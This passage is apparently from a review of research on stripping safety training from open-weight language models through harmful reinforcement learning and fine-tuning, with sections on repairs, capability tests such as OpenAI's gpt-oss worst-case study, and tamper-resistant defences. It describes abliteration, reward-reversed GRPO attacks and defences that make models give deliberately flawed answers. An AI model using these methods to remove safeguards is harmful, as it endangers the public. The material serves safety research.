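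Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training creates only surface constraints, which a reversed reward cannot rebuild once an attack has broken them. They also tested how the models behaved after small changes to their weights. The original Llama-3-8B stayed safe across a large region around its trained weights. Harmful SFT shrank this region and harmful RL almost eliminated it, so a repair after harmful RL would have almost no safe weights nearby to reach.

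A shortage of refusals to reinforce may be part of the problem. By the formula for mixed groups, a model that complies fully 97% of the time produces a mixed group of four answers only about 12% of the time, compared with 74% for the DeepSeek model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded despite starting with under 2% full compliance, which makes mixed groups similarly rare. The content of the rare exceptions may matter more. Nearly all the attacked model's answers were fully or almost fully harmful, so the reversed reward would mostly have favoured slightly worse answers over good ones. A model can earn that reward by becoming vague or incoherent, which would fit the collapse in conversation ratings. This explanation is a conjecture. The experiment covers only one model and one set of harmful requests, with no harmless ones to reward the model for staying useful,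 so it does not establish that reinforcement learning cannot repair such a model.

### Repairs that use the original model

Other repairs draw on the original model for information about what refusal looked like. Kabir and Tiganj took the refusal direction of the original model, v, and measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along it for the same request. They then corrected the altered model's activations, h:

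corrected h = h + λ × (original strength − altered strength) × v

Setting λ to 1 restores the altered model's exact original strength along that direction and leaves everything else as it was after the attack. The repair worked well on abliterated models, partly on RL-trained models and hardly at all on SFT-trained ones. Abliteration deletes the direction, so putting it back fixes most of the damage. The RL-trained models had kept much more of the direction than the abliterated or SFT-trained ones, so its loss was only part of what had gone wrong. The later layers may also have learned to respond to it differently.

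This experiment is informative, but it is impractical as a repair because it needs the original model's activations for every request. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a permanent version that writes the original refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned model. The method is meant for models that lost some of their refusals during specialist training, not for models that someone attacked.

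Liu and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that keeps the weight changes made by later training within a region estimated to be safe. Its more effective setting lowered the average harmfulness rating of the RL-trained Llama-3-8B from 4.96 to 3.33, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 80.9% to 79.6%. The SFT-trained version's harmfulness rating fell from 4.81 to 3.12. SafeLoRA worked much better than reversing the reward, but the repaired models were still far more harmful than the original, which averaged 1.15. SafeLoRA reduced harmfulness about equally after both attacks, which conflicts with the idea that targeted methods can't repair the damage from SFT.

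### Repair with a few examples

Supervised repair can take very little data when the damage was accidental. Guo, Chen and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 harmless examples and fine-tuned them on ten safety examples, which brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General abilities mostly held up, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Forcing that model to begin its replies with an apology, without any retraining, cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% after the 100-example training. None of these models had been rewarded for harmful answers. Whether ten safety examples would also repair a model after harmful RL is an open question that would be easy to test.

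The newest repair study, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), also concerns accidental damage. It covers VibeThinker-3B, a small model that, after training for reasoning, gave more unsafe answers than the model it was built on. The researchers used evolution strategies, a method that makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores their answers and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. They also pulled the weights back towards their starting values, which limited side effects. Using 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, they reduced the share of unsafe answers from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the original model's 10.5%. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 93.0% to 92.5%.

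GRPO with the same reward made no clear difference to safety, at 15.2%, and accuracy in mathematics fell to 88.0%. The two runs used different numbers of requests and answers, so the result does not prove that evolution strategies are better. The same language model supplied the rewards and judged the final answers, which may make the successful run look better than it was.

Latif and colleagues added a safety instruction during training, to make sure that there were some safe answers to reinforce, and removed it for the test. The same approach might work where the reversed reward failed, because Kabir and Tiganj's RL-trained models refused far more often when given a similar instruction, and a repair needs such refusals to reinforce. It would have to correct many more unsafe answers than in VibeThinker-3B, however, since it would start from a rate of 97% rather than 15%.

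## Willingness to help and ability to help

A model that no longer refuses a harmful request may still be unable to help, because its answer may be vague, incomplete or wrong. Most attack success rates measure willingness, because evaluators don't check whether an answer would work. Feng and colleagues observe that few benchmarks measure whether a model can carry out complex and dangerous tasks.

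An attacker can increase a model's ability to help with harmful tasks as well as its willingness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning a model to perform better at harmful tasks separately from undoing its safety training. Most studies of harmful RL only undo safety training, so how dangerous the resulting model is depends on what it could already do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

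### Expert questions with a harmful purpose

Feng and colleagues built a test called WMDP-evil from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about specialist knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Many of the original questions are ordinary technical ones that a model has little reason to refuse. The researchers used a language model to reword each question so that the asker states a harmful purpose but the correct answer stays the same. They kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. To score well, a model has to answer these questions instead of refusing, and get them right.

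| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| SFT, gentle | 42.0% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| SFT, medium | 42.3% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| SFT, strong | 36.2% | 11.8% | 25.2% |
| RL | 50.0% | 65.3% | 50.1% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The unmodified models scored well below that, which suggests that they refused many questions. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 15%. If its answers were no better than guesses, it answered about 60% of the questions. If they were right as often as those of the RL-trained version, which scored 65%, it answered only 23%. In the second case, the attack did not improve the model's ability to answer, and the whole rise in score came from the model no longer refusing.

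After medium SFT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.1%, even though that training had lowered its MMLU-Pro score. If the SFT answers didn't teach the model the relevant facts, the original model must have been able to get at least about 52% right, and at least 37 of the 50 points that RL added came from the model no longer refusing.

The other 13 points more likely reflect recovered ability than new ability. The original model could probably already have answered more than 52% correctly, and SFT had damaged some of that ability. RL is unlikely to have added new knowledge, because the grader rewarded harmfulness and could not check specialist facts, and the model's MMLU-Pro score was the same after RL as before. The unmodified model's score on the neutral WMDP questions would largely settle whether the ability was new, but Feng and colleagues' comparison of the attacks does not include it.

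The researchers conclude that RL leaves a model much more proficient at complex harmful tasks than SFT does, with an improvement of 50.1%. That figure depends on which SFT runs are compared. Against the best SFT run for each model, RL's average score is 55.2% to SFT's 41.4%, an improvement of 33%. When the researchers repeated the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, RL scored 55.0% and the better SFT run scored 50.9%. RL scored higher in every one of these comparisons, and on most ordinary benchmarks, but the four-point lead with LoRA would not matter much to an attacker.

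The LoRA runs also show that models with similar compliance rates can differ in ability. RL with LoRA produced almost the same share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests as full RL (77.6% against 78.6%), but scored ten points lower on WMDP-evil.

### What a multiple-choice score can show

Strong SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's WMDP-evil score to 11.8%, below its score before the attack, even though the model now answered most StrongREJECT requests harmfully. Lost knowledge can't explain a score so far below chance, and the model still did reasonably well on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test. The model may have responded to the stated harmful purpose by writing a paragraph instead of picking an option. If so, WMDP-evil measures the form of an answer as well as willingness and knowledge, and the lowest SFT scores are weaker evidence about ability than they seem.

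Guessing also inflates the higher scores. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 65.3% then means that the model can answer 54% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 52.1% means that it can answer 36%. Real models can often rule out one or two options, so even these figures are probably slightly too high.

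Choosing the right fact from a list of four is much easier than recalling it unprompted, combining it with others and noticing when something has gone wrong. The score after RL shows that the model kept its specialist knowledge and would share it with someone who announced a harmful purpose, but not that it could guide that person through a real project. A low score would be more informative, provided the model was trying to answer, because a model that can't recognise the right answer is unlikely to be much use for anything harder.

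### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues tried to measure both willingness and ability before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Besides removing the refusals of gpt-oss-120b, they trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology version practised specialist questions with a web browser, and the cybersecurity version practised on challenges from public security competitions. OpenAI also tracks a third kind of risk, AI that speeds up its own development, but the researchers left it out because the model was far below the level of concern.

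They compared the results with o3, a strong closed model from OpenAI, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, so that the comparison would measure ability.

The biology scores rose substantially, most of all on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored about zero on these because it refused to answer, while the trained version passed the estimated expert score of 20%. This rise mostly reflects ability that the refusals had hidden. The other three of OpenAI's own biology tests asked largely harmless questions, which the released model seldom refused. On one of them, which involved finding errors in laboratory procedures, the trained model still scored below human experts, even though the researchers had prepared training data specifically for that skill.

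The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but on most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

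The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Before a release, overestimating this is safer than underestimating it.

In cybersecurity, training made almost no difference. Scores on the hardest competition challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Supervised training and repeated sampling within the model's attempts didn't help much either.

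Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which a little more training in the subject did not fix. With no refusals to remove, further training by a skilled team added little, so the cybersecurity experiment is a rough control for the biology one.

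The study also included a small test of whether reducing biology data in pre-training limits a model's ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose pre-training data had not been reduced in this way. Stricter filtering may limit ability more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found it effective in specialised protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

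### From test scores to a release

OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat. It had already judged o3 to be below that level. Since the trained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, Wallace and colleagues concluded that even a well-funded attacker was unlikely to raise it to "High". They also judged that the release would add only slightly to what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

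The argument depends on o3 being a sound reference point and on the tests reflecting real danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for difficult steps, and that several have margins of error of a few percentage points. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, which also involves materials, physical work and motivation, and nobody has a good way to test the risk from end to end. A high test score therefore doesn't establish that a model would make an attack feasible. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights can't wait for better evidence, and these scores are more relevant than a refusal rate that an attacker can reduce to zero.

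### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

It is hard to tell how widely other developers have followed OpenAI's example of testing a model's capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues now describe such tests as a necessary step for any open-weight release, in a framework that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai. They argue that developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights.

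Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a careful, staged approach. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced the model in August and held back the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Selected security partners tested it first in controlled settings. It is unclear from that description whether anyone tested a copy fine-tuned for harm. The delay at least gave defenders some time to prepare.

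GLM-5.3 also differs from gpt-oss in that Z.ai deliberately trained it on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI treated that kind of training as something an attacker might add, but the downloaded GLM-5.3 already has much of the resulting ability. This changes what testers would look for in a worst-case test.

Government testers at the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, examined another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, days before the planned release of its weights in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, so its scores are a fairly direct measure of its ability. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, compared with 11 for the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, which the testers ran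 without system-level safeguards. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven.

The security company Irregular reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model substantially more reliable than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, but recorded no verified successes by the model on the harder set of problems.

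The government assessment describes no fine-tuning, so its figures are best read as a minimum for what an attacker could get from Kimi K3. It also used only a small set of tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for an attack, so success there doesn't show that an attack would succeed against a well-run company.

RAND's researchers did look at altered models. They tested several open-weight models for biological risk, found them about as capable as frontier models, and described removing the safeguards as trivial and cheap. These findings sound more alarming than the Kimi K3 result, but the two teams tested different subjects and may have used quite different measures. The gap between open and closed models can easily be small in answering biology questions and large in long, autonomous computer tasks.

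### How long a worst-case result lasts

A worst-case test shows what one team got from a model with the data, tools and training methods the team had at the time. Such tests come closer to the worst case than ordinary testing does, but a better-equipped team might always get further, so Tse and colleagues go too far in saying that they give tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their own test might have fallen short of the worst case, including small training sets, simple tools and the chance that more pre-training would restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

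The history of GLM-5.3 suggests that this shortfall can be large. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built the model on the same base as June's GLM-5.2, and that the company attributes all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and new training environments. GLM-5.3 scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on one internal benchmark. A tester who gave GLM-5.2 a little extra training in June, and saw as little effect as OpenAI had in 2025, would have badly underestimated what the same base could support two months later. Few attackers have a developer's resources, but some of what developers learn reaches everyone else through papers and public software.

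The frontier model used for comparison also changes over time. In 2025, a model weaker than OpenAI's o3 was weaker than a model that OpenAI considered below its High level. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had rated a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. An open-weight model could now be well behind the best closed model and still be dangerous. A developer who wants to repeat OpenAI's reasoning therefore has to compare the altered model with a fixed level of harm rather than with the current frontier.

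Comparison with other open-weight models has a similar weakness. If every developer shows only that a release adds little beyond the strongest open-weight model already available, a series of acceptable steps can add up to an increase in risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues also recommend reviewing the cumulative trend, and repeating the affected tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially.

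Developers can use later tests when planning their next release, but they can't take back weights they have already released. Attackers in 2027 will be able to use that year's methods on the gpt-oss weights from 2025, though they will probably have little reason to if stronger open-weight models are available by then. So the age of OpenAI's result matters less for gpt-oss itself than for anyone who cites the result as evidence that newer models are safe to release.

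## Tamper-resistant defences built for supervised attacks

Tamper-resistant training changes a model's weights before release so that later harmful training either fails or ruins the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences, nearly all designed to stop harmful SFT. Most of those later tested against harmful RL failed. But most of these defences also fail against supervised attacks that are longer or more carefully tuned than the ones their designers tried, so much of the weakness is not specific to RL.

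### Rehearsing the attack before release

Tamper-resistant defences mainly work by simulating an attacker during training and adjusting the model's weights until the simulated attack stops working. The best-known example is TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

TAR trains a model with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for a number of steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures how far the attack got and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack, which starts from the adjusted weights, gets less far. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process sets the starting point for another. Meta-learning is usually used to find weights from which a model can learn a new task in as few steps as possible, but TAR uses it to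 find weights from which the model learns nothing harmful for as many steps as possible.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a general formula for defences of this kind:

defence loss = ordinary loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ′)

Here θ is the weights the developer will release, and θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack. The ordinary loss keeps the released model safe and useful, and λ sets how strongly training favours resistance to the attack. In one version of TAR, the penalty is lowest when the attacked copy has maximum entropy on harmful text, meaning it spreads its predictions evenly over all tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a copy would have a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, on every token of a harmful answer, so it would have learned nothing about which words come next.

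The simulated attacks in TAR lasted at most 64 steps, but the loss on harmful data stayed high throughout a real supervised attack of 1,000 steps. The researchers also tried simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Longer ones gave more protection, so a developer could apparently increase resistance by using more computing power.

### Other ways to block or spoil harmful training

Some defences aim, like TAR, to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour:

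- RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful answers towards random noise, which leaves later training less to build on.
- T-Vaccine disturbs the activations in selected, safety-critical layers while the model practises refusing, so that its refusals survive similar disturbances later.
- Booster simulates a single step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step helped.

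Others let the harmful training proceed but try to make it destroy the model's general abilities:

- CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversations with a fixed error token.
- SEAM shapes the weights so that updates which improve harmful answers make ordinary answers worse.
- SDD pairs harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers, such as instructions for making coffee. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, argue that an attacker who trains the model away from these good answers will damage its ability to follow any instruction.

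Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that each one relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some protect against weight changes up to a certain size, some protect against a short simulated attack, and others depend on a link between harmful and ordinary behaviour that exists at release. Nothing maintains any of these protections once the attacker starts changing the weights.

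### Fixed answers and sampled answers

A defender can guess much of what a harmful supervised fine-tuning (SFT) attack will involve. The attacker will raise the probability of prewritten harmful answers, and the defender can simulate the attack using thousands of similar answers from public datasets.

Harmful RL is harder for a defender to anticipate because the model writes its own answers, which change from round to round as the model is updated. The updates also directly lower the probability of refusals. In the earlier example of four answers to one request, the three refusals and near-refusals all received negative advantages. A supervised attack trains only on harmful answers and makes refusals less likely as a side effect, so a defence trained only against SFT has not been trained to resist updates that directly penalise refusals.

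Both teams that tested such defences against GRPO suggest that the defences fail because they were designed for supervised attacks. Feng and colleagues argue that SFT follows a stable path towards fixed answers, which a defender can simulate, while RL's path is harder to predict. Liu and colleagues attribute T-Vaccine's failure to its reliance on static data. Their measurements on an undefended model fit this account, because RL shifted the model's predictions on harmful requests much less than SFT did. If the defences failed only against large changes, they should have resisted RL more easily, so the direction of the change probably matters as well as its size. A simpler explanation for much of this evidence could be that these defences are weak against any attack their designers did not simulate.

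### Results against harmful RL

*Evaluating Defences Against Unsafe Feedback in RLHF*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, found that such defences often failed against algorithms older than GRPO. Domenic Rosati led both that study and the work on RepNoise.

Feng and colleagues applied RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM to Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, then attacked each protected model with four RL algorithms, including GRPO. The defences held briefly but failed within 50 training steps. In all 48 runs, the final share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests was between 46% and 86%. The table gives averages over the three models and, for the results after RL, over the four algorithms. The last two columns show each defence's effect on the models before any attack.

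| Defence | Harmful answers before RL | Harmful answers after RL | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 77.9% | 81.1% | 95.3% |
| RepNoise | 3.1% | 74.7% | 63.3% | 46.4% |
| CTRAP | 0.2% | 72.9% | 59.5% | 80.4% |
| Booster | 0.0% | 65.9% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| SEAM | 3.3% | 71.2% | 48.1% | 44.4% |

The defences reduced the final share of harmful answers by 3 to 12 percentage points, but each one also lowered the models' scores in school mathematics by at least 17 points. Models with RepNoise or SEAM answered fewer than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, which checks for needless refusals. Few developers would release a model with such losses, even if the protection lasted.

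The attack succeeded even though Booster and CTRAP had brought both Qwen models down to 0% on the 313 StrongREJECT requests (first column). RL needs some answers that score better than others, so a defence that eliminated harmful answers entirely ought to keep harmful RL from getting started. However, a test of that size can miss rare harmful answers, and the grader in these experiments scored on a continuous scale, so it could rank one refusal above another.

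CTRAP and SEAM failed even to leave the attacker with a broken model. After GRPO, the protected versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored about 53% on WMDP-evil, the test of specialist questions with a stated harmful purpose, up from 7.5% with CTRAP and 14.4% with SEAM. The undefended model reached 65.4%. Some of that 12-point difference probably comes from damage the defences did before the attack, since the protected models were already worse at ordinary tasks.

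Booster limited this ability most. Its models averaged 30% on WMDP-evil after RL, compared with 54% for undefended models. However, Booster had already lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by about a third before the attack, so part of its apparent success comes from making the models less capable overall.

Feng and colleagues ran these older methods with default settings when comparing them with their own defence. Better settings might have improved the results somewhat, but the final scores were so close to those of undefended models that tuning would have to help a great deal to change the conclusion.

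Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine on Llama-3-8B against SFT and RL attacks. When the attacks used their 64 harmful requests, T-Vaccine lowered the success rate of SFT by 14.7 points and of RL by 6.7 points. When the attacks used a mixture of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, it lowered the success rate of SFT by 6.0 points, but the success rate of RL rose by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. They conclude that T-Vaccine almost completely loses its protective effect against RL.

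It isn't clear that T-Vaccine failed much worse against RL than against SFT, because RL's success rate without the defence was already so close to 100%. If the undefended models succeeded as often as in the paper's main comparison (84.3% of the time after SFT and 96.9% after RL), T-Vaccine roughly doubled the share of answers that fell short of the top harmfulness rating after SFT, from 16% to 30%, and tripled it after RL, from 3% to 10%. An attacker using RL still gets a fully harmful answer nine times out of ten, so the defence has failed for practical purposes.

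SafeLoRA, the repair method described earlier, worked about equally well after the RL and SFT attacks. Its effects were also similar at a weaker setting, where it reduced the average harmfulness rating by only 0.28 points after RL and 0.32 after SFT.

### The same defences against stronger supervised attacks

Two studies from 2026 suggest that these defences do not resist even SFT well enough for developers to keep them and just add protection against RL.

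*TamperBench* attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Eight of the attacks were forms of supervised fine-tuning, including two with harmless data, and the ninth altered a model's internal activations while it answered. None used reinforcement learning. For each model and attack, the researchers searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT.

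Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had protected and published. The TAR version was the most resistant to attack, with a worst-case score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Around 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

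The researchers also built their own protected models using seven published defences. After malicious attacks, models with Booster or SDD had average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing on a test where most questions have ten options. Even so, the average harmfulness score after the attacks was still at least 0.70.

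In one *TamperBench* experiment, the researchers weakened the supervised attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. Booster then cut Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no configuration of either defence brought any model's score below 0.82. So the defences do work against roughly the attack they were built for. This may explain why papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands of training steps when, according to a review that *TamperBench* cites, outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

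Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences, including Booster, CTRAP and SDD, to four models and continued the same supervised training for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended more harmful than it started. The increase averaged 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. In the most forceful runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

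One exception was VAA, a defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model handles worst. It kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the protected model started with much lower general ability than the unprotected one (0.425 against 0.664). In some other runs, such as CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose only as ability fell. The attacker then gets a less capable model, which is part of what CTRAP is designed to achieve.

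The next table brings the two kinds of evidence together.

| Defence | Harmful RL | Longer or better-tuned SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Failed | Mostly failed |
| CTRAP | Failed | Mostly failed |
| T-Vaccine | Failed | Failed |
| RepNoise | Failed | Results vary with the set-up |
| SEAM | Failed | Not in these studies |
| TAR | Not tested by Feng and colleagues or Liu and colleagues | Mostly failed |
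| SDD | Not tested by Feng and colleagues or Liu and colleagues | Mostly failed |

The RepNoise entry is based on a 2025 study by Xiangyu Qi and others. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the study found that merely repeating a supervised attack with different random seeds could overturn the published conclusions about RepNoise and TAR.

Booster, CTRAP and T-Vaccine failed against both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL attacks, so a weakness specific to RL probably doesn't explain most of the damage. The T-Vaccine results hint that RL does some additional damage, but one model and one defence aren't enough to establish how much. TAR does poorly even against the supervised attacks it was designed for, so there is little reason to expect it to succeed against RL, though a direct test would be better evidence than this inference from its SFT results.

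### Longer rehearsals

If defences fail because they rehearse attacks that are too short, longer rehearsals should help. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests this with a method called Patcher. TAR has to simulate a new attack for each adjustment of the original weights, which becomes very expensive as the attacks get longer. Patcher simulates one long attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for many adjustments:

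loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α sets how much the attacked model counts relative to the released one. Training lowers both terms, so the model learns to refuse even after someone adds δ to its weights. The basic version took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, and a version that runs the two stages in parallel took 1.55 times as long. TAR took 2.5 times as long.

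The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a supervised attack of 2,000 steps. Patcher's simulated attacks used harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench requests when the real attack used other BeaverTails examples or examples from two other datasets.

| Safety training | Attack with BeaverTails | Attack with PKU-SafeRLHF | Attack with Toxic-DPO |
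|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| Patcher | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 greatly improved Patcher's protection, but lengthening it further helped less. Booster did no better than ordinary safety training, and TAR did much worse. TAR had helped slightly in *TamperBench*, so this is another sign that its results depend heavily on the set-up.

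The table's columns matter more for harmful RL than its rows. Patcher cut the attack's success rate by about two thirds when the attacker's examples came from the dataset used in its rehearsal. With Toxic-DPO, the improvement over ordinary training was less than five points. Patcher's simulated attacker copies harmful answers from a dataset, and harmful RL has no such dataset. The paper's main experiments include no RL attack, but the drop in benefit from the first column to the last suggests that a longer supervised rehearsal would not be enough. A defender would probably have to rehearse RL itself.

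### Letting refusal go and spoiling the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich instead assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals, and tries to make its answers unreliable afterwards. The method still simulates an attack during training, but the attack is abliteration, an edit that suppresses the refusal direction. The model learns to answer dangerous requests in that altered state with fluent instructions that contain a critical error. Other parts of the training keep the unaltered model refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones as before.

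A model can evidently learn to behave differently before and after abliteration. In a test with a harmless marker phrase, Qwen3-14B trained under the simulated edit produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. With the same training but no simulated edit, the figures were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

Russinovich applied the full method to eight models from five families. For seven models, a language-model judge found fatal errors in 51% to 90% of the answers they gave after abliteration. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20% and failed the study's standard.

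The method was built against a different attack, but much of its effect carried over to harmful RL in Qwen3-14B, the only model tested. More than half of the model's answers still had fatal errors after the most intensive attack. After a lighter one, the share was 63% on requests it had not seen in training. This is probably because the grader rewarded direct, detailed compliance and could not check facts. A confident wrong answer scored as high as a right one, so training did not push the model to correct its errors. A third version of the attack, with a modified reward, lowered the rate of fatal errors to 32%. That is still above the 9% to 12% seen without the defence, but it shows that the protection depends on what the grader measures.

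Some correct answers remain among the wrong ones. With considerable extra effort, a simulated attacker could assemble complete, correct procedures from Qwen3-14B's answers for 8% of the tested requests, and from Qwen3.5-27B's for 63%. The claims also exclude attackers who have their own source of correct information. The method suits only new models, because an attacker can use the ordinary version of a model if it is already public.

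Deliberate errors can make a dangerous procedure more dangerous. An audit found that errors might have this effect in 6.9% of the defended model's outputs, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from an undefended model. People who innocently download a modified copy could also receive confident falsehoods. Russinovich says that safe deployment would need stronger supervision of the false content than the study achieved.

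### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these defences begin with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters hazardous texts out of the pre-training data, so that a model without refusals would still have little dangerous knowledge to provide.

In principle, filtering should hold up better against harmful RL than against harmful SFT, because RL mostly reinforces answers that the model can already produce, while a supervised attacker can supply the missing texts. Filtering might therefore work best against RL attacks, which refusal-based defences resist poorly.

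There is little direct evidence on how well data filtering withstands RL. Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not compare filtering with the other defences, and *TamperBench* excludes safeguards that rely on a model's lack of knowledge, although its tools could test them. The closest to an RL test is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, but the reduction in biology data there was too mild to show much about thorough filtering.

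Filtering also cannot protect a model that is already trained, as Russinovich points out. For a new model, a developer could combine filtering with one of the other defences. The most important test would be to train a thoroughly filtered model with a harmful grader and then have experts check whether its answers are correct. A compliance rate would miss the effect of filtering because it doesn't measure correctness.

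## Defences designed against harmful RL in released weights

If a model gives exactly the same refusal every time, harmful RL has nothing to reinforce. Two defences from 2025 try to bring a model close to that state before its developer releases the weights. Reward Neutralization trains the model to give short refusals that contain nothing worth rewarding. TokenBuncher trains it to predict each word of a refusal with near certainty, and adds noise that ruins the answers if an attack changes its behaviour anyway. Both kept harmfulness low in their designers' tests, and TokenBuncher did far better than four defences built for supervised attacks. No outside team appears to have published a test of either.

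### Short refusals

Ordinary refusals often include an explanation, a relevant fact or a safer alternative. Because their content differs, a grader can score some higher than others. In the earlier example, a refusal with a little information scored 0.1 and a plain one scored 0. Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, proposed Reward Neutralization to remove those differences.

The defence uses GRPO, the same algorithm as most attacks. Its grader gives the highest marks to refusals with the least information and penalises explanations and technical details, even in an answer that refuses. Cao trained the models separately for two areas of harm, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with 60 to 80 prompts for each. The defensive reward levelled off after about 60 to 80 steps.

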